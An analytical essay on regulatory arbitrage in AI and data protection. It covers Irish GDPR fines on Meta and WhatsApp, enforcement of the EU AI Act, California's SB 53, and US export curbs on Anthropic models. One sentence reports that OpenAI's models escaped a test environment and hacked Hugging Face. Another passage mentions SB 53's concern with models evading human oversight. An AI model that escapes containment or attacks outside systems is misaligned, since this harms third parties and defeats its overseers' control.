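The WhatsApp case of 2021 shows how much the dispute procedure can change a fine. In 2018 the Irish regulator began investigating whether WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had properly told people how it shared their data. It proposed a fine of €30–50 million in its draft decision. Eight authorities objected to the fine and other points, according to BIIA, a trade association for information companies. The Irish regulator triggered the dispute procedure on 3 June 2021 (Data Protection Commission, 2022). On 28 July the European Data Protection Board instructed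 it to reassess and increase the fine. The final fine was €225 million (Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*), between 4.5 and 7.5 times what Ireland had proposed.

Part of the disagreement was about how to calculate the fine. The Board required Ireland to take account of the whole Facebook group's turnover and to count all the infringements instead of only the most serious. Using group turnover matters a great deal when a company has a small Irish subsidiary and a very rich parent. The dispute took less than two months of a case that lasted nearly three years, so most of the delay came before the other authorities had a draft to object to.

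### The Meta decisions of 2022 and 2023

Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in late 2021. Three of the next disputes were about more than the size of a fine. In September 2022 the Irish regulator fined Meta €405 million over Instagram's treatment of children's data, which included making their accounts public by default. The European Data Protection Board had told the regulator to add a finding that Instagram lacked a legal basis for publishing some children's contact details.

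The second dispute concerned personalised advertising, the core of Meta's business. On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept it. Meta answered that the advertising was part of its contract with each user and so did not need separate consent. In its draft, the Irish regulator accepted that Meta could in principle rely on a contract, and found only that it had explained this badly. Ten of the 47 authorities concerned objected, and the Board sided with them in December 2022. In final decisions announced in January 2023, the Irish regulator rejected the contract argument and fined Meta €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram. The complaints had taken more than four and a half years, during which Meta went on showing the advertisements.

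The Board also told Ireland to open a wider investigation into Meta's use of sensitive data. Ireland considered this an overreach and sued, but the EU's General Court ruled against it in January 2025. The Board can therefore make a lead authority investigate matters the authority has chosen not to examine, which limits how far a company can benefit from a regulator that keeps its investigations narrow.

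In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. The regulator's draft decision had ordered Meta to suspend the transfers but proposed no fine. Four authorities objected, and the Board required a fine of at least 20% of the legal maximum. That maximum was 4% of worldwide turnover, or roughly €4.4 billion for Meta, so the final fine was still towards the bottom of the permitted range.

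| Case | Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | At most €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, advertising (announced January 2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook, transfers to the United States (May 2023) | No fine | €1.2 billion |

The highest fines proposed in the three Meta cases in the table totalled €86 million. The final fines came to €1,635 million, about nineteen times as much. Payment takes longer because an Irish court must confirm a fine before the regulator can collect it, and Meta appealed.

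The suspension order probably worried Meta more than the fine. The company had told investors that without a lawful way to transfer data it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe. In July 2023, before the deadline to stop the transfers, the Commission approved a new agreement with the United States that made them lawful again, so Meta did not have to stop them. Meta's warning may have added to the pressure for an agreement, but thousands of other companies needed one too.

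### Capture, caution or too few staff

Between 2020 and 2023 the Board settled nine disputes of this kind by binding decision, eight over Irish drafts and one over a French draft. Ireland's share is high partly because it supervises many of the largest companies. The Board did not accept every objection, but most outcomes went against the Irish regulator. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2023 that the Board had overruled about three-quarters of Ireland's decisions in major EU cases.

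The same group was the source of the figure in ITPro's headline, that Ireland had failed to resolve 98% of such cases. The group counted draft decisions sent to other authorities. The Irish regulator counted closed complaints, and said it had concluded about two-thirds of its cross-border complaints by the end of 2021. Both figures can be right, because Irish law lets the regulator close a complaint by amicable settlement, without a draft decision for other authorities to examine. A settlement may satisfy the person who complained while leaving the practice unchanged for everyone else.

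Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, academics who study the politics of AI regulation, write that technology companies "successfully captured" the Irish regulator, but their article offers no evidence for the claim. Capture would explain the draft decision that accepted Meta's contract argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the regulator's own proposal to stop Facebook's transatlantic transfers. A shortage of staff could explain slow cases but not the draft decision, which was a legal judgement. The regulator may also have been cautious about losing in court to companies with large legal budgets, which would lead to long investigations and modest fines even if it had no wish to favour the companies.

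The regulator has defended its investigations as thorough and legally sound, and notes that it issued two-thirds of the fines in Europe in 2022 by value. That is a fair answer to the charge of inactivity, but other authorities had insisted on much of that amount. Its budget roughly doubled between 2018 and 2022, from about €12 million to €23 million, so lack of money became a weaker excuse. In 2025 the government revived the suspicion of regulatory capture by appointing a commissioner who had worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp. That past work is a reason to watch for conflicts of interest, but it does not show that any decision was improper.

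In more recent cases, no other authority objected to Ireland's draft decisions. Ireland fined LinkedIn €310 million and Meta €251 million in late 2024, and TikTok €530 million in May 2025. The most likely explanation is that the Irish regulator learned from its earlier defeats what the others would accept. If so, the right to object has an effect even when no authority uses it, much as a port's power to detain ships influences registries whose ships it never detains.

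The power to overrule a draft decision does not shorten the years it can take to produce one. The EU adopted a procedural regulation in November 2025 to deal with this delay. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate and send out a draft, with up to 12 months more for the most complex cases. It must also give the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that they can dispute the scope of a case before it is nearly finished. Under these limits, Ireland would have had to circulate a draft on the 2018 advertising complaints by about August 2020 at the latest, but it did so in October 2021.

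### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has no lead authority of this kind. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, describes a hybrid of EU and national enforcement. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, which are the products and services that people use. The strictest of these rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those that rank job applicants or control a product's safety functions.

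| What needs checking | Who enforces the rules |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the same corporate group as its model | AI Office, with exceptions |
| AI built into a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office, with exceptions |
| A hiring tool that another company builds on the model | National authorities |
| Police or border-control AI | National authorities |

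The second and third rows come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. It puts the AI Office in charge of supervising systems whose developer belongs to the same group as the model's developer, even if the two are separate companies. A developer therefore cannot escape the AI Office's supervision by moving its chatbot to another subsidiary, the kind of relabelling American banks used with their swaps. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include AI covered by product-safety laws and systems used in law enforcement, finance and the courts.

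For the systems left to national authorities, each authority enforces the AI Act in its own market. Suppose a Dublin company sells a hiring tool in Spain. If the Spanish authority finds that the tool breaks the rules and the company does not fix it, Spain can restrict the tool on its own market and notify the other member states. The measure stands if nobody objects within three months, and the Commission settles any dispute. The company cannot avoid the Spanish authority by choosing a main establishment elsewhere, although a weak authority in Spain would still leave people there with less protection.

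A developer that needs an outside assessment can still choose any approved assessment body in the EU, and the certificate is valid throughout the Union. National "notifying authorities" approve and monitor these bodies. A lenient assessor could attract customers from other countries, as a lax aircraft register can, but most high-risk uses outside regulated products need only the developer's own assessment. The main exception is biometric identification.

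Central enforcement stops a model developer from picking a favourable national regulator, but it also makes enforcement depend on a single office. In the WhatsApp case eight authorities could force a higher fine, but no national authority can overrule the Commission if it is lenient with a model developer. The European AI Board, where the member states sit, only advises and coordinates. The Omnibus lets national authorities ask the AI Office to act on a system under its supervision. The office can refuse, but it must say within four months whether it will act and explain any refusal.

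The Commission's powers over AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A month later, the Commission sent information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

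Its staff is small for the task. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that put the AI safety unit at about 40 people and found that budget limits had hampered enforcement. The investigation also found the Commission undecided about tougher regulation, given the economic and geopolitical downsides if other countries did not follow. Even when companies cannot choose their regulator, it may still hold back for fear of losing investment.

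The Act also leaves a legal gap that more staff would not close. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was unclear whether the Commission could intervene, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

### Late authorities and postponed duties

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would approve the assessment bodies and those that would carry out "market surveillance", the checking of systems already on sale. Most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the appointments. Kroet (2025) reported that Germany was among those that missed the deadline. In September, the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) found that only seven of the 27 member states had set up even the required single point of contact. By March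 2026 the Commission listed eight.

As of 17 June 2026, nine states had named both kinds of authority, twelve had named one or had plans under way, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had named neither, according to a tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk. Germany's upper house has since cleared the law that gives this role to the Federal Network Agency, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement by the testing industry association TÜV-Verband.

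Even these counts are uncertain. The tracker classes Denmark as ready because a law naming its authorities took effect in August 2025, but a year later the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that the country had not appointed a national supervisor. Naming authorities in law is also only a first step. Euronews (2025) described Ireland as one of the few states that were ready, with about 15 authorities, while Cyprus has one body for everything. Neither number indicates how many inspectors there are or whether they understand the systems they will have to check.

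In the Omnibus, the European Union postponed the main high-risk duties for everyone, citing the late appointment of national authorities and delays to the technical standards that explain how to comply. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one of the standards for high-risk systems in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

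| Rules | Original start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 2 February 2025 | In force, with new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

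The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of high-risk duties would have applied. As with the bank trading rules, companies that had prepared on time had spent money early, while those that had waited gained another 16 months. This time, however, the EU delayed largely because its own governments and standards bodies had not done their share of the preparation, and it was not waiting for the United States.

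A grace period gives developers a benefit beyond the later dates themselves. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it can keep selling identical units without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. A company could therefore release a system in November 2027 and sell it for years under the old conditions. Software that needs frequent changes will lose this exemption sooner than a fixed component in a machine.

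Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment postponed these demands without fixing them. But even lighter duties would need someone to enforce them. The European Commission has said it may open infringement proceedings against states that fail to name a market surveillance authority. Without that pressure, a government would lose little by naming one late, since its companies benefit from the postponement too.

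## Whether AI developers would relocate

Inside the EU, a company that develops general-purpose AI models cannot choose a more lenient national regulator, because the European Commission supervises those models itself. The company could still stop serving Europe, or leave California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and a state law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026. Whether leaving either place would free it from the rules there depends on which part of the company leaves.

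### Which rules follow a developer

A developer can move its headquarters, its research staff, the legal entity that releases its models, or the places where it offers them. Most duties under the EU AI Act depend on where a developer offers its models. Under Article 2, the Act covers any provider that places a model or system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and companies elsewhere if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Singapore would have the same duties under the Act for a chatbot that still had users in the EU.

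California's law, SB 53, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large" frontier developer, one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, has heavier duties. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. These definitions don't mention where the developer or its customers are. In practice, a Californian court needs some connection with the state before it can hear a case, so a developer with no staff, assets or customers there would be hard to sue.

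| What moves | Effect under the AI Act | Effect under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | None for models offered in the EU | Duties stay the same on paper, but enforcement may be harder |
| Research staff | Little for released models, possibly more for models used only inside the company | Staff abroad may lose the law's protection for whistleblowers |
| Releasing entity | The new entity becomes the provider | The revenue of the whole group still counts |
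| Place of offering | Most duties end if the model and its output stay out of the EU | Duties on internal use continue |

Changing the legal entity is the least effective way to avoid the rules. If a group earning $5 billion a year put its models in a subsidiary earning $10 million, the subsidiary would still be a large frontier developer under SB 53, which counts affiliates' revenue. American banks could take their London affiliates out of the swap rules by deleting a guarantee, but an AI group would have to give up control of the subsidiary to exclude the group's revenue.

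A developer would also save little by relocating to avoid SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The leading companies published safety plans of this kind before the law required them, and would probably continue to do so elsewhere. In the decision rule used earlier, S is so small that even a cheap move would cost more than it saved.

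### Threats to leave Europe and California

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters in London that his company would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would cease operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. Altman had objected to drafts that might have classed models such as GPT-4 as high-risk. The final Act gave general-purpose models a separate and mostly lighter set of duties, but his remark probably was not decisive. OpenAI had lobbied for a change of this kind since 2022, and in late 2023 France and Germany pressed for lighter treatment of their own developers. Lancieri and colleagues say that one of these developers, the French company Mistral, partly captured the European rules. Because Mistral was European, it had influence without needing to threaten to leave.

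OpenAI kept its headquarters in San Francisco but opened an office in Dublin later in 2023. In February 2024 it made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, which let it deal with the Irish regulator under the one-stop shop.

The argument came up again in California over SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. In August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that it would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever the developer was based. Wiener had the better argument, even though Kwon was talking about people rather than companies, because an engineer who moves to Texas gains no freedom from the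 bill if it also covers the Texan employer.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of how people used them. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he clearly had the industry's location in mind. Because of the veto, nobody learned whether the engineers would have left.

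Technology companies sometimes leave California. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, and called a California law on schools and gender identity the final straw. A month later he supported the AI bill SB 1047. Judging by the dates alone, someone could have mistaken the bill for the reason he moved the companies.

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if state officials blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave. In October the attorney general allowed the restructuring, with conditions, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had told the attorney general that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued. SB 53 had become law a month earlier, and both OpenAI and Anthropic stayed. Anthropic has since asked for stronger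 state powers, telling the governor in October 2026 that California should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Developers have been more willing to withhold a single product than to leave. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to personal data being used in training. In June 2024 Apple postponed its new AI features in the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. It brought most of them to European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American users got them.

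Meta withheld its products for longer. In July 2024 it said it would not release in the EU its next models able to handle images, because regulation there was unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, a family of downloadable models, denied people and companies based in the EU the rights to the versions that could handle images, and the licence for Llama 4 did the same in April 2025. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built on the models, and Meta went on running Facebook and Instagram in Europe.

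These cases show that developers can withhold a product without losing much, but they are weak evidence about the effects of the AI Act. The Italian order and Meta's main complaint were about data protection, and Apple's was about competition rules. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025.

### Comply, evade or withdraw

Lancieri and colleagues model such episodes as a game. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, the company complies or evades. If the company evades, the regulator either tolerates this or escalates, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. The company can also withdraw from the market, as Google did when it pulled its search engine from mainland China in 2010 after a dispute over censorship. The four possible outcomes are therefore no regulation, compliance, partial evasion and withdrawal.

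A hypothetical example shows why developers rarely withdraw. Suppose the European market is worth 100 a year to a developer, compliance costs 15, and a developer caught evading the rules must pay a fine of 60 and then comply.

| Choice | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|
| Comply | 85 |
| Evade, and the regulator tolerates it | 100 |
| Evade, and the regulator acts | 25 |
| Withdraw | 0 |

A developer gains more by evading the rules than by complying if the chance of enforcement is below one in five. Leaving the market makes sense only if compliance costs more than the whole market is worth, which is why Altman's remark was hard to believe. Delaying a single product can make sense at a lower compliance cost. If a new feature would earn 3 in its first year in Europe but the legal work would cost 5, the developer can wait until the law is clearer and keep its other sales.

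Evasion deserves more attention than relocation because the Commission has so few staff to evaluate models. A developer that expects no inspection can stay in Europe, publish the required documents and do less testing than they describe. This would be the kind of enforcement gap that port inspectors look for on ships.

A large market can also export its rules. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. If meeting the strictest standard everywhere costs less than making two versions of a product, the company makes one version that follows the European rule and sells it worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched its phones to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

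Whether AI developers apply a European rule worldwide depends on which stage of development it affects. Training a leading model is so expensive that a developer would rarely train a second one for Europe. A duty that affects training, such as the EU AI Act's requirement for a copyright policy, can therefore influence the model that everyone uses. Safety tests carried out for the European Commission also give the developer information about the same model in Brazil. But a developer can easily add a label, add an age check or block a feature in one region alone. Apple and Meta were able to delay features in Europe because they could divide their products this way.

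Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries keep control of what matters most to them, such as data or computing infrastructure, and cooperate selectively on the rest. Their full article, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), suggests that countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules, but that high stakes will push governments towards isolation.

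They also interpreted President Trump's January 2025 executive order, which revoked earlier safety measures, as a possible invitation to move operations to the United States. Most of the leading Western developers were already there, and for them arbitrage has meant staying and deciding when to enter Europe. The saving from permissive American rules went mostly to companies that had no need to move, so a count of relocations would not measure it.

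### Models used only inside a company

A market-access rule works because the company wants to sell something, but a developer can also keep a model to itself and use it to write software, run experiments or design the next model. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*), and companies may never release some other models.

Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, calls it an open question whether the AI Act covers such use. Several phrases in Article 2 suggest that it does. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and systems elsewhere whose output people use in the EU. If a Californian developer lets its engineers in Paris work with an unreleased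 system, the first two phrases could apply. If only its Californian staff use the system but they send the results to Paris, the third could apply.

Two exemptions in Article 2 suggest the opposite. One covers systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reconciles them with the rest of the article by reading it to exempt work before a model's first internal use and to cover any use after that, unless the sole purpose is scientific research. On this reading, a model that designs experiments and also drafts contracts for the legal department loses the scientific research exemption.

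The argument is harder to make for the duties on dangerous models. Article 2 mentions putting *systems* into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing them on the market. The Act's preamble adds that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would call its research internal, but a regulator could reply that a model used to build the next commercial product is essential to providing that product. Both readings are plausible, and the choice between them determines whether the Commission can oversee the use of AI to develop more capable AI, which the EU's code of practice lists as a source of systemic risk.

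Part of the gap closes if a developer later puts the model on the European market, because the developer's duty to manage serious risks then covers the model's whole life, including development. Under the code, the developer also describes how it has used the model to build or test others. This helps the regulator understand past risks, but any accident during internal use before release would already have happened, and the duty never applies to a model that stays inside the company.

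SB 53 expressly covers internal use. A large developer's safety plan must address catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. By default, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

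A developer's options therefore change when it uses a model only internally. Withdrawal is meaningless because the developer has no European sales of that model to give up. Evasion is easier because no customer or rival can examine the model. The developer could also weaken the EU's claim by blocking access for its European offices, which costs far less than closing them. The Brussels effect disappears too, since there is no European version for the rest of the world to copy.

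The location of a developer's headquarters and staff matters more for a model it never releases than for a public chatbot. The developer of such a model cannot escape SB 53 by refusing Californian customers, but it could make the law hard to enforce by moving its people and assets out of the state. A developer could also avoid the duty to report on internal use without moving, because SB 53 defines a large developer by revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built an AI system more capable than people. A developer with that plan could spend billions of investors' dollars on training and still not count as large.

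### Whether Washington would let a company go

Leaving the United States altogether raises a different problem, because the government may restrict foreign access to a developer's models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order included the company's own foreign employees, so it had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the reported weakness minor.

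On 28 June Austria published a letter in which Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalisation, asked the European Commission to explore establishing Anthropic in the EU, with "legal certainty, market access, capital" and suitable values. He did not explain how this could happen, and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026), a Reuters report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, describes the shutdown as affecting only users outside the United States, but Anthropic said in its own statement that it affected everyone.

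The US Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic did not move its headquarters. The invitation had come when the company was least able to use it, because the order prohibited giving the two models to engineers in Vienna.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. Export law can treat access by a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Foreign researchers at a company planning to leave could therefore lose access to its models before it relocated.

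The order fits an argument made in Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from an AI safety organisation. To escape American control, the essay reasons, a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. The executive branch could stop this with two powers that need no new vote in Congress:

- Export regulations already cover advanced AI chips, and taking a controlled chip abroad is an export even if the owner does not sell it.
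- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, after finding an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad.

A company could not leave the United States secretly, because it would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of people and move very large amounts of money and equipment. If it abandoned its American assets, it would lose its models, much of its computing capacity and its American investors. Any foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to avoid the company. Redwood Research concludes that an AI company cannot credibly bargain by threatening to relocate.

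The legal part of the argument is strong but not certain. In 2020 two federal courts stopped the first Trump administration from using the emergency powers act against TikTok, partly because the act protects the exchange of "informational materials". A developer could argue that this protection covers a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The protection excludes some material under export controls, so this defence might fail. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling that the act does not authorise tariffs is another possible obstacle, but Redwood Research argues that the ruling does not extend to blocking transactions, because a tariff is a tax and blocking a transaction is a restriction. A company might eventually win in court, but it could not easily keep its staff, customers and investors waiting during the case.

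The essay predicts a political uproar if a leading company announced its departure, as there would be if the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it was moving to Canada. But a company could move gradually by opening a London office, hiring its next hundred researchers there and signing contracts with foreign data centres, and each step would look like ordinary expansion. Redwood Research expects a backlash against this too, but gives less evidence for it. The government could still stop the company from transferring a new model to the foreign office, but it could do less about expertise that researchers there had already built up.

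New firms avoid much of the difficulty of relocating because they have nothing in the United States to leave behind. Three researchers who had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Redwood Research argues that what departing researchers remember is probably not enough to compete with the American leaders, and that Washington can press chipmakers not to supply a company that has left. This suggests that a new foreign firm could still be founded but would struggle to reach the frontier if Washington opposed it. If researchers left one at a time, a country could lose much of an industry without any company relocating.

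A US ally would find it difficult to protect an AI company that moved there against American wishes. Redwood Research points to the American sanctions on Iran. An EU law forbade European companies to obey those sanctions, but many large ones left Iran after 2018 anyway because they needed access to American banks and customers. The essay gives less weight to how an ally could retaliate. For instance, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a serious dispute with Europe would also hurt the United States. An ally might therefore be able to negotiate for part of the company, such as a large research centre with limits on which models it holds, even if it could not get the whole company.

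The Redwood argument matters least where the federal government wants lighter rules. Washington has no obvious reason to stop a company from moving from California to Texas, and might welcome the pressure on California. Export controls would not stop a company from withdrawing a product from Europe, because withdrawal reduces exports. Most of the threats AI companies have made were of these two kinds. They are weak because of the reach of SB 53 and the value of the European market. The president's power to block a departure from the United States does not make them any weaker.

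A government that favours light rules can also be unpredictable. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June Politico report that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown worse than anything his predecessor had proposed. *Push for AI regulation mounts as talk of AI's "existential" risks go mainstream* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September the president was resisting calls to slow AI development while attacking Anthropic. A company might want to leave to escape arbitrary treatment rather than to find a laxer regulator. Anthropic responded to the June order by asking for a lawful, transparent procedure through which the government could block unsafe models, and its October letter to Newsom is consistent with that position.

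### Small operators offshore

These obstacles do little to stop someone who downloads a model another company has published and runs it on a rented server. At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour per chip, eight chips running all year cost about $175,000, and small models need only one chip. The operator can incorporate in one country, rent the server in another and take payment through a third. In the decision rule, K is tiny and L may be zero because the operator has no established business in a large market to lose.

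*Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) compares relocation by AI developers with offshore finance. In one example, a firm wants to sell political disinformation that its home country prohibits. A Bermudian holding company runs a model licensed from Ireland in a Brazilian data centre and sends the profits to Guernsey. Nussbaum reasons that if shipowners can escape regulation with vessels that anyone can see and track, digital systems should be even harder to constrain.

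Small AI operators have little to fear from exclusion, so they are closer to the sanctioned tankers than to ships on the large open registries. Nussbaum's elaborate corporate chain may be unnecessary, because a customer who wants disinformation can download a model and produce it at home. The police there are more likely to find the customer than the software.

SB 53 does not cover operators who host or lightly adapt a published model, because they have not carried out the enormous training run that makes a company a frontier developer. It therefore gives them no reason to move offshore. The EU AI Act formally applies to many of them, because it covers foreign services that Europeans use. Its exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to prohibited or high-risk uses, and a business that charges for access to a hosted system probably could not rely on it. But a fine does little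 to deter a company that has no European assets and whose owner can abandon it and start another.

Services that create fake nude images of real people are an early example. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company, Joy Timeline HK, to stop it from advertising its CrushAI apps on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its ad reviews. The company was harder for European or American regulators to reach because it was in Hong Kong, but it still needed an American platform to find customers.

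Governments can also limit offshore services through the companies those services depend on. App stores, advertising platforms, payment companies and cloud providers can refuse to serve them, as dockers can refuse to unload a ship. Nussbaum expects governments to enlist large technology companies for this, as they enlisted banks against money laundering, but warns that it may not work very well. This approach should work best against businesses that need many paying customers. An operator who serves a few criminals, takes cryptocurrency and finds clients by private message depends on fewer such companies.

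For the most dangerous capabilities, the remaining point of control is the original developer's decision to publish the weights. A regulator can require tests before that decision, and both the AI Act and SB 53 place duties on developers who release the largest models openly. After publication, the developer can withdraw the licence or take down the download page, but other people will still have their copies.

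## Whether AI computing capacity would relocate

An AI developer can stay in San Francisco and train its models on chips in Texas, Finland or Abu Dhabi. Compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, can move without the company, much as a bank can book a trade abroad without moving its traders. Moving compute frees the developer from a rule only if the rule depends on where the chips are, and few AI safety rules do.

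### Where the chips are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that about 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The estimate comes mainly from customs records, which are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and ship them from there. It measures chips by performance and includes those that China makes itself. The American share is rising, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026 (何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

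Customs records show where chips arrived, but a chip that entered Malaysia legally may since have gone to China. Epoch AI has counted known computing clusters by location, and in May 2025 it estimated that about three-quarters of their combined performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses little.

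A data centre can involve a host country, a foreign owner and a tenant from a third country, as a leased aircraft can. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and some of it is outside the United States. Most of the leading developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) finds the same split between location and ownership across the wider industry. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while its own companies hold one position.

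### Why chips can be far from their users

AI models can be trained far from their customers. The chips in a training run are usually close to one another because they constantly exchange results, but the finished model is a file that can be sent anywhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour.

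Running a finished model is different because each request has to travel to the chips and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip between San Francisco and Abu Dhabi, some 13,000 kilometres apart, takes at least 130 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice this delay, but it might stop a factory robot from working properly. In *The Compute Coalition*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) judge that delay matters little in most uses today. They expect it to matter more for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. Some countries' privacy laws also require companies to process certain data within their borders.

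A developer can use distant AI chips by renting them from a cloud provider. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that this makes the chips different from missiles, which a country must physically possess to use.

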